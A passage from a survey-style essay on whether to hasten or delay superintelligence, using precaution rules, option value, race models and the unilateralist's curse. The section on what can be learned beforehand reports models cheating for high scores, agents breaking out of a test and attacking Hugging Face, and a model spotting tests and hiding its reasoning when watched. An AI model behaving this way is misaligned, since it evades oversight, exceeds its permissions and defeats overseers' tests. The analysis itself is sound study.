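A different cautious rule is to minimize the largest possible regret. An act's regret is the gap between its expected value and that of the best available act. The director's regret is 20 for launching if *p* is 0.2, and 40 for holding back if *p* is 0.8. This rule therefore favors launching, so two rules that both sound cautious lead to opposite acts.

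Maximin also fails if the status quo could end in catastrophe. A plague that a superintelligence would have prevented might kill everybody, so the worst outcome is 0 whether or not we hasten the singularity. The philosopher Neil Manson pressed this objection in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), arguing that if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid an act, it also forbids the precaution, which might lead to catastrophe too. For example, a ban on AI could start a war between the governments that enforce it and those that resist.

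Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate change, tried to say when the worst-case rule is reasonable. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he adapted conditions from John Rawls:

- The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
- The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that the cautious act secures.
- The other acts have outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept.
- The threatened outcomes are realistic possibilities.

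A singularity meets the condition about probabilities, and extinction is hard to accept. The main dispute used to be whether extinction was a realistic possibility. Jeroen Hopster defends precaution as a rule for cases where cost–benefit analysis gives no answer, but he reports wide agreement that a far-fetched threat does not justify it. The objection that extinction is far-fetched is weaker now that AI agents have broken into other companies' computers.

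The condition about gains is harder to meet. A healthy person of thirty who enjoys her life may not care much about living for a thousand years. A man of sixty with an incurable cancer cares a great deal about gains above the minimum, and he can hardly accept the minimum itself. Gardiner's principle therefore clearly counts against hastening for people who find the present good enough, but it gives much less guidance to people who are dying.

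*There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the search for a single principle and argues that a few precautionary practices from navigation systems together fit people's intuitions better than Gardiner's rule does. A captain in fog, for example, slows down, posts a lookout and keeps the ship where it can still turn, without comparing the worst outcome of sailing with the worst outcome of staying in port.

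### Does total ignorance cancel out?

One argument for haste is that we should ignore the long-run effects of a singularity because nobody can foresee them. For every story in which an early launch leads to a better distant future, there is another in which it leads to a worse one. If these stories cancel out, only the near-term benefits remain, and these, such as earlier cures, favour haste.

The argument draws on an older debate about whether anybody can know the consequences of an act. James Lenman (2000), in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman whose descendants include Adolf Hitler. Lenman thought people are clueless about nearly all the consequences of what they do. The effects do not fade over time. As Greaves explains, helping an old lady across the road holds up traffic for a few seconds, which changes when some couples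 conceive and therefore which children are born.

These effects will not actually cancel out. If each is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the typical total is about 8 units after a hundred effects and about 80 after ten thousand. Greaves argues that they cancel in *expectation*, which is enough for a decision. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a dictator, but so might leaving her on the kerb, and we have no reason to think either more likely. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless.

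Cluelessness is complex when there are specific reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes malaria bednets. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and the arguments that this does good in the long run are not symmetrical with the arguments that it does harm. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes.

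If her distinction holds, hastening a singularity involves both kinds. Launching on Tuesday instead of Wednesday changes which children are born, and the mirror stories about that effect cancel. But an earlier launch also leaves less time for safety research, shortens the period in which a nuclear war could come first, and favours whoever is ahead. These reasons point in different directions, and they need not balance.

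Near-term benefits are also a weaker reason to launch than the argument implies. A small bonus would settle the matter if launching and holding back had exactly the same long-run value, but in the director's example launching is worth something between 20 and 80 and holding back is worth 40. If earlier cures add 5 to launching, the range becomes 25 to 85, which still includes 40, so the bonus does not settle the choice. *Should you go with your best guess* draws the same distinction, allowing that people may have no reason to call most attempts to help the far future good, bad or precisely neutral.

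Cancellation would also have to be nearly exact. If the near-term benefits are worth 1 and the long-run future is worth a million, the benefits decide the matter only if hastening changes the chance of reaching that future by less than one in a million. Someone totally ignorant of the outcome could not know that the change is that small. The near-term benefits also depend on the uncertain outcome, since there would be no cures if the launch killed everyone.

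A director may still decide to set aside every effect she is clueless about. That is itself a moral rule, and she would need to defend it, because the effects will happen whether or not she counts them.

### Outcomes and arguments nobody has listed

The rules so far assume a complete list of outcomes. In a talk, Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, explained how a consideration that nobody had noticed can reverse a decision. His example is whether to fund nanotechnology, which builds things molecule by molecule:

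1. Fund it, because it could transform medicine and energy.
2. Do not fund it, because terrorists could turn it into a weapon of mass destruction.
3. Fund it, because somebody will build it anyway and responsible people should get there first.
4. Do not fund it, because responsible people are already ahead, and extra money only leaves less time to prepare.
5. Fund it at once, because nobody prepares seriously until a big project starts, and a project that starts early takes longer to finish.
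6. Oppose it, because superintelligence should come first and could then remove the danger.
7. Do not oppose it, because that would alienate the scientists whose help is needed to make it safer.

Bostrom called this a deliberation ladder and saw no reason to think that the last known consideration was the final one. The question of whether to hasten AI has a similar ladder. If three more considerations remain and each has a 20% chance of reversing the verdict, the final verdict has only a 61% chance of matching the present one.

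The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) proposed in "Reverse Bayesianism" that when someone learns of a new possible outcome, the old outcomes should keep their relative odds. If the director gives success 60% and extinction 40%, then learns of a third outcome and gives it 50%, the others fall to 30% and 20%. This rule applies after somebody has thought of the outcome. She can't use it to work out how much probability to reserve beforehand, or what the outcome will be worth.

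The probability she reserves for unlisted outcomes can decide whether launching is better. Suppose she reserves 10% for them, gives them an average value of *v*, and divides the rest equally between a good launch and a bad one. Launching is then worth 45 + 0.1*v*, which beats the status quo only if *v* is above −50. The value of a world full of lasting torment could be far below that. The status quo may hold surprises too, but people have lived in something like it for a long time.

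Bostrom himself suggests a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome. A chess player who cannot calculate to the end of the game does something similar when she judges a position by her pieces and the safety of her king. With maxipok, the director does not have to list every possible utopia, but she must still judge whether an earlier launch makes an acceptable outcome more likely.

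### Waiting in order to learn

The director has so far had to choose between launching and never launching. If she can wait and learn more, most of the disagreement disappears. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher 1974) explains why. A government that leaves a valley alone can still build a dam there later, but it cannot get the valley back after flooding it. If people will learn more about what the valley is worth, the freedom to decide later has a value, called option value, which a simple comparison of average benefits leaves out.

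Suppose waiting reduces the final payoff by 5 and reveals whether the launch would be good. The director then launches if it would be, ending with 95, and otherwise keeps the status quo, ending with 35. Waiting is therefore worth 95*p* + 35(1 − *p*), or 35 + 60*p*. When *p* is 0.2, waiting is worth 47, launching now 20, and never launching 40. When *p* is 0.8, the values are 83, 80 and 40. Waiting beats both alternatives throughout the experts' range, so the director does not need to know which expert is right.

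| Rule | Launch now or never | If she can also wait |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value, with a best guess of 0.5 | launch (50 against 40) | wait (65) |
| Liberal rule for a range | either | wait |
| Best of the lowest expected values | never (40 against 20) | wait (47) |
| Smallest possible regret | launch (20 against 40) | wait (0) |
| Best of the worst outcomes | never (40 against 0) | never (40 against 35) |

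Waiting is still the wrong choice only under strict maximin, because a director who gives up 5 for the information may end with 35 instead of 40. The rule is too cautious for most purposes, since a director who follows it would not give up 5 to find out whether she could gain 60.

The result assumes that the world stays the same while she waits. A rival might launch a careless system first, or a war might put worse people in charge of the machine. Suppose that waiting has a 50% chance of ending in a worse launch worth 20. The value of waiting then falls from 35 + 60*p* to the average of that and 20, which is 27.5 + 30*p*. At *p* = 0.2 waiting is worth 33.5, less than the 40 from never launching, and at *p* = 0.8 it is worth 51.5, less than the 80 from launching now. Waiting comes closest to being best at *p* = 0.4, where it is worth 39.5 and both alternatives are worth 40, so it is not the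 best choice at any value of *p*.

Much smaller dangers also matter, because waiting beats both alternatives throughout the range only if the chance of a worse launch is below about 5%. The director avoids having to know *p* by assuming how events will go during the delay, which is almost as hard to know.

Waiting also has no option value unless she can act on what she learns. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates the ability to evaluate risk from the ability to restrain development when safety requires it. A company with excellent risk reports gets no option value from them if its investors would force a launch regardless.

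### Plans that hold up in many futures

Robust decision making is a method for problems with several unknowns of this kind. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts use a computer to test each plan in thousands of possible futures, without deciding which is most likely. They look for the conditions in which a promising plan does badly, change the plan to protect against them, and test it again. A robust plan need not be the best in any particular future, as long as it is rarely much worse than the best.

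The director can do a small version by hand. The next table shows the largest regret for each option when *p* can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

| Chance that waiting ends in a worse launch | Wait | Launch now | Never launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 27 | 43 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 24.3 | 40 |
| 25% | 12.8 | 20.3 | 40 |
| 50% | 28.5 | 20 | 40 |

If waiting carries a 10% chance of a worse launch, it is no longer always best, but it is never much worse than launching now. Waiting has the smaller maximum regret until that chance reaches about 37%. Above that, launching now has the smaller maximum regret, even though it has an 80% chance of killing everybody at the lower end of the range. Anyone who thinks missed benefits and extinction do not belong on one scale should not use regret to choose between launching and waiting.

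The table is more useful for improving the plan. Waiting fails mainly when it ends in a worse launch, so the director should spend part of the delay preventing that, such as by guarding the system against theft. But analysts can plan this way only for dangers they have put into the model. They also choose which futures to simulate, so a plan's failure in 300 of 1,000 simulated futures does not mean it has a 30% chance of failing.

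Some measures are worthwhile under almost any probabilities. Edward Rubin argues in *Beneficial Precaution* that governments could have built mass transit and renewable energy during the three decades when specialists disagreed about climate change, and that this would have brought benefits even if the sceptics had been right. For a singularity, by which he means the point when machines design, build and operate other machines, he recommends job retraining, more money for the arts and an education that prepares people for leisure. These measures might help a democracy survive mass unemployment, but they would not protect anyone from a machine that killed everybody.

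Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, apply similar reasoning to the danger itself. They want the United States to take low-regret steps now so that it could slow automated AI research later if the risks prove serious. These steps would create the option to slow down without committing anyone to use it. Eventually there will be no low-regret steps left to take, and the director will still have to decide whether to launch.

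### Could a pause lose the chance for good?

In a November LessWrong post, *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) reverses the argument from option value. The post claims that only two basic forces drive AI progress: Moore's law, which is slow, and growing investment, which depends on momentum and market sentiment. A pause would break that momentum, and an AI winter would probably follow. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk, and concludes that people should build it while the money is available.

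If a pause permanently removed the option to launch, waiting and launching would both be irreversible, and Arrow and Fisher's argument would no longer be enough to justify waiting. Waiting could still be the better choice. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a pause permanently rules out superintelligence and leaves the world at 35. Otherwise, the director learns whether the launch would be good, as before. Waiting is then worth 35 + 30*p*, which is more than either alternative when *p* is between about 0.17 and 0.5.

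The value of ordinary life matters more to the result. If a world without superintelligence is worth 10 instead of 40, because everyone in it grows old and dies, the same pause is worth 5 + 45*p*, and launching now is better for any *p* above about 0.09. So wolajacy's conclusion can follow, but it depends mostly on a moral judgement about how bad the present is, and people who enjoy their lives or care about later generations have reason to reject that judgement.

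The claim that the chance would never return is also doubtful. Investors lost interest in AI in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and came back both times. Chips, data centres and published methods would survive a pause, and wolajacy accepts that Moore's law would keep making computers cheaper. A delay of decades is more likely than a permanent loss. Such a delay would be terrible for many people now alive but would matter little on the impersonal view.

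A pause need not cut off the industry's income either. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that companies could stop building more powerful models while customers kept using the current ones and businesses found new uses for them, so investors would still have a source of returns. The METR assessment of Anthropic gives a further reason for doubt, since it found that progress had sped up without faster growth in training compute.

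Others expect a pause now to make later pauses easier. *AI pause* argues that nobody can stop AI at the exact moment it becomes dangerous, because stopping takes time, and that one successful pause would make another much more likely. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, similarly thinks that people should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down sharply when it matters. An early pause would create an option if they are right, but destroy one if wolajacy is right. No country has tried a long pause in AI, so there is little evidence for either view.

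### What anyone can learn before the event

Waiting has option value only if the director learns something in the meantime, which the example guaranteed by assuming that the director learns the truth. If Vinge was right that prediction fails at a singularity, observations made beforehand may provide little evidence about what comes afterwards.

Christiano argues that present training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that punishing models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. He thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, with the main differences being that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim to take over completely. If people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance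 of a takeover at roughly even.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a dangerous system that recognises a test may pass it. This is the weak point of Bostrom's testing policy. According to Rodriguez, safety testers found that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading.

A director can work out how good a test must be to justify waiting for it. Suppose that safe systems always pass and that the test catches a share *d* of dangerous ones. With *p* at 0.5 and a loss of 5 from waiting, waiting is worth 45 + 20*d*, compared with 50 for launching now. That comes to 65 for a perfect test and 55 for one that catches half the dangerous systems, but if the test catches less than a quarter, launching now is better. A failure proves the system dangerous, while a pass on the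 test that catches half raises the chance of a good launch only from 50% to 67%. Waiting is therefore more likely to produce a conclusive reason to hold back than to go ahead.

Developers could also learn by moving in small steps. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers pass each successive capability threshold only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient, and that the first test should be whether people can still monitor the system. Suppose that nine steps go well. Under a standard formula that starts by treating every level of risk as equally likely, the tenth step has a 10 in 11 chance of going well, but there is only about an even chance that the next nine steps all go well. This calculation also assumes that the steps are alike. The step at which a system first becomes able to defeat its overseers differs from every earlier one, so a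 long safe record may provide almost no evidence about it.

The speed of the transition affects how much people can learn during it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call early safety research nearsighted because, as in Bostrom's two-phase model, researchers learn more once they can study something close to the real system. A transition that takes years or decades might therefore make safety research several times more valuable, and wider public concern might lead to hundreds of times as much of it. They conclude that people should push for a slow transition but direct present research at a fast one, because a fast one would leave little time for more research. Even in a slow transition, the director would not learn what a superintelligence will want after a thousand years.

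## Game theory: races and actors who decide alone

In the last section, rivals mattered only because waiting might lead to a worse launch by someone else. But each rival also acts partly on guesses about what the others will do. As a result, a decision that would be right for one decision-maker acting for the whole world can be wrong for each laboratory.

Suppose two laboratories could each launch a superintelligence today, with a 50% chance that it goes well, or spend a year on tests that raise the chance to 80%. A single decision-maker for the whole world who valued the added safety more than a year's benefits would wait. But each laboratory also cares about being first. A good launch is worth 100 to whoever makes it, and a bad one leaves everybody with 0. If both launch at the same time, each is equally likely to come first. The table gives a laboratory's average result.

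| What the two laboratories do | If the loser of a safe race gets 0 | If the loser gets 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 40 | 56 |
| It launches now, the rival waits | 50 | 50 |
| Both launch now | 25 | 35 |
| It waits, the rival launches now | 0 | 20 |

In the middle column, launching now is better whatever the rival does. Both laboratories therefore launch and average 25, although they would have averaged 40 if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the last column, a laboratory does best by matching its rival, so it should wait if it is more than about 71% sure that the rival will too. The main obstacle to waiting is then a lack of trust.

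### A race among teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams give up when they compete to build AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise there is a disaster.

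Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* measures hostility between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, skill decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners on safety.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But the team also adds *ε* to the risk whenever it wins, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when

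*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this is greater than 1, teams choose full safety. Full safety is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. The next table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with *μ* = 2.

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
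|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

A team with no rivals would choose full safety, because in this model the only drawback of safety is that it slows a team relative to its rivals. All the danger in the table therefore comes from competition. Less hostility between teams always lowers the risk, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

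More teams usually raise the risk of disaster, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take most of the risks, and a weak team rarely beats four others. With *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know how they compare with their rivals. A team without this information can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would win it the race or only add risk when it was already winning. If every team's capability is public, a leader with a close rival knows that it must cut corners to stay ahead.

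However, the risk can be lower when all capabilities are public than when they are private. With two teams and both *μ* and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 67% if all capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

Luck makes a larger difference. In the original model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win sometimes. They found that public information about capability is safer than private information unless a small lead is likely enough to decide the race. States that learn they are far apart compete less, which lowers the risk, while states that learn they are close compete harder. Full safety lowers a side's score, and in their main illustration private information becomes safer once a lead of a tenth of that reduction gives about a 65% chance of winning.

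One historical example that Emery-Xu and colleagues use is the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The case shows how a false belief can intensify a race. However, Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate the model and did not test it on a full set of races.

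The best AI models have recently stayed in first place for only about seven weeks. If a lead that small can decide the race, laboratories may make the race more dangerous by publishing exactly how capable they are, but openness is probably safer if luck still matters a lot.

### Does a worse catastrophe deter anyone?

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that rivals would not hold back even if a failed launch could kill them all. Suppose a launch has an even chance of success. The side that launches gains 100 if it succeeds, both sides lose 300 if it fails, and the launcher loses 10 either way. The launcher can therefore expect 50 − 150 − 10, or −110. The other side gains nothing from a success but still loses 300 from a failure, so it can expect −150. Each side therefore prefers to launch first, although both would be better off if nobody launched.

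A larger catastrophe lowers both figures equally, so it doesn't change the comparison. With these figures, competing sides launch once the prize is worth more than 20. A side without rivals would wait until it was worth 320, and a planner who counted both sides' losses would wait until it was worth 620.

The argument depends on the assumption that the rival will launch if you do not. If the rival instead launches with probability *q*, and otherwise nobody does, your expected loss from holding back is 150*q*. Launching is then better only if *q* is above 73%. If the loss from a catastrophe is 3,000 instead of 300, *q* must be above 97%. So a worse catastrophe does give you more reason to hold back, as long as the rival might hold back too.

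Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing, with none. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and a small lead matters a good deal, their formulas give these results:

- If losing control would cost less than about 1.6 times the value of winning safely, both states race.
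- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each prefers to pause if the other does, so the outcome depends on trust.
- Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

An uneven race can be worse than an even one. If the leader would win nine times in ten when both sides make the same choice, and the harm from losing control would be about 1 to 3.7 times the value of the prize, the leader pauses but the laggard races to overtake it.

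The two models differ mainly in what a cautious side can still achieve. In Tan's model, the second mover has lost, whereas in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses while an equal rival races still wins about 18% of the time, and wins safely. "Pausing" here therefore means careful development, and a state that really stopped would have no such chance. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

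Tan proposes changing the payoffs, for example by promising the runner-up a share of the gains. In the example above, a share of about 48% would make competing sides wait as long as the planner would. But a winner with overwhelming power might break the promise, and nobody could enforce it.

### The unilateralist's curse

A harmful launch can happen even if nobody is selfish or afraid of losing. Suppose five laboratories all want what is best for the world, but each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful launch to be good. The chance that at least one launches is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten laboratories it is 65%, and with twenty it is 88%.

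*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem and compared it with an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated the object's value. Even if no laboratory is biased towards launching, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, and the more laboratories there are, the further its estimate is likely to be from the truth. The 41% figure assumes that the laboratories' errors are independent. If all five relied on the same flawed test, they would mostly be wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken launch would be closer to 10%.

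One of three proposed remedies is for the actors to pool their evidence and discuss it. This is hard when the evidence is secret or dangerous to share, and people who have seen the same facts may still disagree.

An actor can also correct for the unilateralist's curse on its own. Before launching, a laboratory would ask what the launch is probably worth if everyone else has considered it and decided against it. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead if its estimate is above zero, but four actors should each require an estimate one standard deviation above zero. Few real decisions come with the numbers needed for this calculation.

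Finally, actors can keep their own opinions but let the group decide. A majority vote among the five laboratories would cut the chance of a harmful launch from 41% to under 1%, because at least three would have to be wrong. Even letting one arbitrarily chosen director decide for all five would cut it to 10%. American biologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until a conference could agree on guidelines.

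A vote among those able to launch would exclude everyone who thought the technology too dangerous to develop, and everyone else a launch would affect. A laboratory might also vote and then ignore the result. National laws can bind the laboratories in one country, but whether a launch happens may then depend on the most permissive country, as it would otherwise depend on the most optimistic laboratory.

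The curse also applies when any one actor can block something good. If five states must all ratify a sound treaty to slow AI down, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty has a 41% chance of failing. A beneficial launch that any of five governments could veto would face the same risk.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support deferring to the group, and cites Bostrom and colleagues' concession that their principle might not have improved the past. Many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may simply be better remembered, and that earlier societies may have been too obedient for other reasons. The historical record also contains only mistakes that humanity survived. Thomas Austin released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859 and they destroyed large areas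 of farmland, but people survived and could learn from the mistake.

### "Better us than them"

Careful actors often justify joining a race by saying that a careless rival would otherwise win it, as the heads of several AI companies have done. Tan's model includes this motive as a "saviour premium", equal to the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two sides' chances of a safe launch. If the loss is 300 units and a laboratory thinks its own launch is ten percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's, the premium for going first is 30 units. The premium grows with the size of the loss, so the people who fear AI most can have the strongest motive to race.

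Joining a race can also make everyone less careful. Suppose that, without a race, a careful laboratory's launch would carry a 20% risk and its rival's would carry a 40% risk. If the careful laboratory stays out, the world faces the 40% risk. If it joins, both laboratories hurry, and the risks rise to 30% and 50%. If each is equally likely to win, the average risk is still 40%, and joining has only brought the launch forward. Joining lowers the risk only if the careful laboratory has a better than even chance of winning.

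The argument therefore holds only if the laboratory would be safer than its rival even while racing, is likely enough to win, and has a rival that would have launched even if the laboratory had stayed out. Each rival can believe it is the safer one, though at most one is right. Because of the unilateralist's curse, the laboratory most eager to save the world by winning the race may be the one that has most overestimated its own safety.

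The corresponding argument for slowing down is that a careful laboratory should leave the race so that others can take their time. In the example, leaving lowers the risk if the laboratory would have won less than half the time. The argument works only if the remaining rivals spend the extra time on safety. Removing a team usually helps in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, but the teams in that model differ only in capability. In reality, the team that leaves may be the most careful one.

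### Moving now to avoid an overhang

If unused hardware or know-how builds up during a delay, this "overhang" could make progress sudden when the delay ends. If the computing power available for training doubles every year, a three-year pause might end with one eightfold jump instead of three doublings. Developers who didn't pause would get three chances to notice a problem before it became unmanageable.

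This is a reason to hasten only if hardware keeps accumulating during the pause, developers then use it all at once, and they would learn more from smaller steps than from three extra years of research. A pause that reduced AI companies' income might slow their purchases of chips, while faster progress could attract money to buy many more. Developers could also bring the stored hardware into use gradually. A single decision-maker for the whole world could insist on this, but competing laboratories might each fear being the slowest. Much of the danger from an overhang therefore comes from the race.

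Limits on hardware do not stop know-how from building up. 80,000 Hours (2026), an organisation that gives career advice, compares a cap on computing power with a limit on a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. A pause that covered research as well as hardware would leave less of an overhang, but would be harder to enforce.

Another argument for slowing down now is that a later pause would put a company further behind. If OpenAI stopped for a month today, its competitors would get about a month ahead. 80,000 Hours argues that once a competitor's AI could do all the research, the same pause might put OpenAI behind by several months of progress. This is a good reason for an early pause only if automated research is that much faster and the early pause establishes rules or inspections that make a later one possible.

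### "It will happen anyway"

If a rival will launch an equally risky system next month whatever anyone does, launching today adds little danger, but it also brings the benefits forward by only a month. To justify a launch this way, an actor must be nearly sure that the rival would launch, that the rival's system would be no safer, and that its own choice does not affect the rival's.

People have overestimated a rival in a race before. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might make an extremely powerful bomb, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on one, and this led to the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Albert Einstein also said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

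The belief can also be self-fulfilling. In the two-laboratory example where the loser gets 40, both laboratories launch if each thinks there is less than a 71% chance that the other will wait, and this appears to confirm each one's doubts about its rival.

A rival may not launch. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competing states, finds that if the state that is behind is weak, or if hostility between it and the leader is only moderate, it will hold off from a dangerous technology unless it catches up. Agreements may also change what a rival does. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides have reason to keep the pact.

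If superintelligence is inevitable, that can equally be a reason to slow down, because a laboratory that holds back does not permanently deprive the world of it. This justifies waiting only if whoever launches instead is at least as careful and the deaths during the delay do not outweigh the added safety.

### What the models leave out

None of these race models includes the deaths and suffering that an earlier launch might prevent. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, full safety takes no extra time unless there is a rival to beat. Such models can therefore explain why competing actors launch too soon by their own standards, but they cannot determine the best launch date. Finding that date requires the timing models and a judgment about whose lives count.

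These models also simplify the competition. Most treat each state as a single actor with one aim, although a government facing an election may want something different from what its country needs in the long run. Many end when somebody wins, but a loser might still build its own system later and cause a catastrophe with it. The players usually choose only once, so they cannot build a reputation, inspect each other or punish a broken promise. The AI is only a prize, even though a sufficiently capable system might act on its own during the race.

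It is also unclear whether people weigh risks as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a race in which a safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also raised the player's own chance of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

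Players were more likely to choose an unsafe move after their opponent had made one, and players who were behind took more risks than those ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so the findings need to be tested in a new experiment. Only the player who had taken the risks could suffer the setback, as in the earlier model in *To regulate or not* (2019), so the experiment cannot show how people would behave if one player's mistake could ruin both.

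## Observed conduct and surveys since 1996

Outside experiments, the closest evidence about how people behave comes from those who have tried to hasten or delay a singularity. This evidence is hard to interpret because nobody can say when AI would have reached its present level without them. Most of them also had money, careers or reputations at stake, and their own statements are often the main source for what they did.

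### Yudkowsky's plan and his reversal

In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 17, published the online essay *Staring into the Singularity*. He wrote that about 150,000 people were dying every day and that a singularity could end this, so he wanted one as soon as possible. By 2000 he had drafted *The Plan to Singularity*, which proposed that programmers write a "seed AI", a program that could understand and rewrite its own code. It would then improve itself until it was superintelligent. He thought the programmers had to finish before somebody fought a war with nanotechnology. That year he helped found the Singularity Institute to build the seed AI.

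In a 2008 series of posts on *Overcoming Bias*, Yudkowsky explained why haste had seemed safe to him. He had reasoned that if anything is truly right, a superintelligence will discover it and act on it, and if nothing is right, people have nothing to lose. But a superintelligence could know what is right and still pursue something else.

He gave up the plan gradually. As a precaution, he began to consider what the machine should do if there were no moral truth for it to find. He would then have to give it a goal himself, and he realized that a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous. Within a few years he had concluded that his early project could have destroyed the world if it had succeeded.

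Nobody built the seed AI. The institute turned to the theory of safe AI, and Yudkowsky now wants a worldwide halt. He changed his mind by thinking about goals, not because of an experiment or accident. Until then, mainly a lack of money and know-how kept him from carrying out a dangerous plan, and a rich laboratory that made the same mistake would not have those limits.

Yudkowsky's warnings may have hastened AI more than his plan did. In February 2023 Sam Altman posted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind get funding, and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, similarly says that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* alarmed Elon Musk and led him to set out to build AGI himself.

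Both stories are plausible, but neither shows how much the warnings sped up AI development. DeepMind might have found other investors a year later. Altman was also teasing a prominent critic of his company. Even so, anyone who publicises the power of superintelligence in order to slow its development should expect some of the audience to want it.

### An AI built to delay the singularity

Goertzel once proposed building a limited superhuman AI to postpone the singularity. His 2012 paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* starts from Chalmers's point that people might choose not to continue toward it. The "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than people, have access to worldwide surveillance, and command a large force of robots. It would prevent anyone from building dangerous technologies, help end disease and scarcity,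 and resist changes to its own goals. Within 200 years it would hand over control to a more intelligent system.

To build a Nanny, people would have to solve much of the problem it is meant to give them time to study. A Nanny able to stop every AI project on Earth would be a singleton, and if its makers gave it slightly wrong goals, nobody could correct them. Goertzel presented the idea as worth exploring, without claiming that people should certainly carry it out. He kept working towards AGI and in 2017 founded SingularityNET, a decentralised market for AI services.

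By September 2026 Goertzel was attacking a much milder form of delay. Two days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower progress, Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, agreed that the risks were real and that developers were not being careful enough. But he thought that sincere worry had become mixed with "crass self-interest" and a kind of elitism. He rejected the idea that the main task is to get AGI into the right hands, because any person or company, himself included, can become grandiose and self-protective under pressure.

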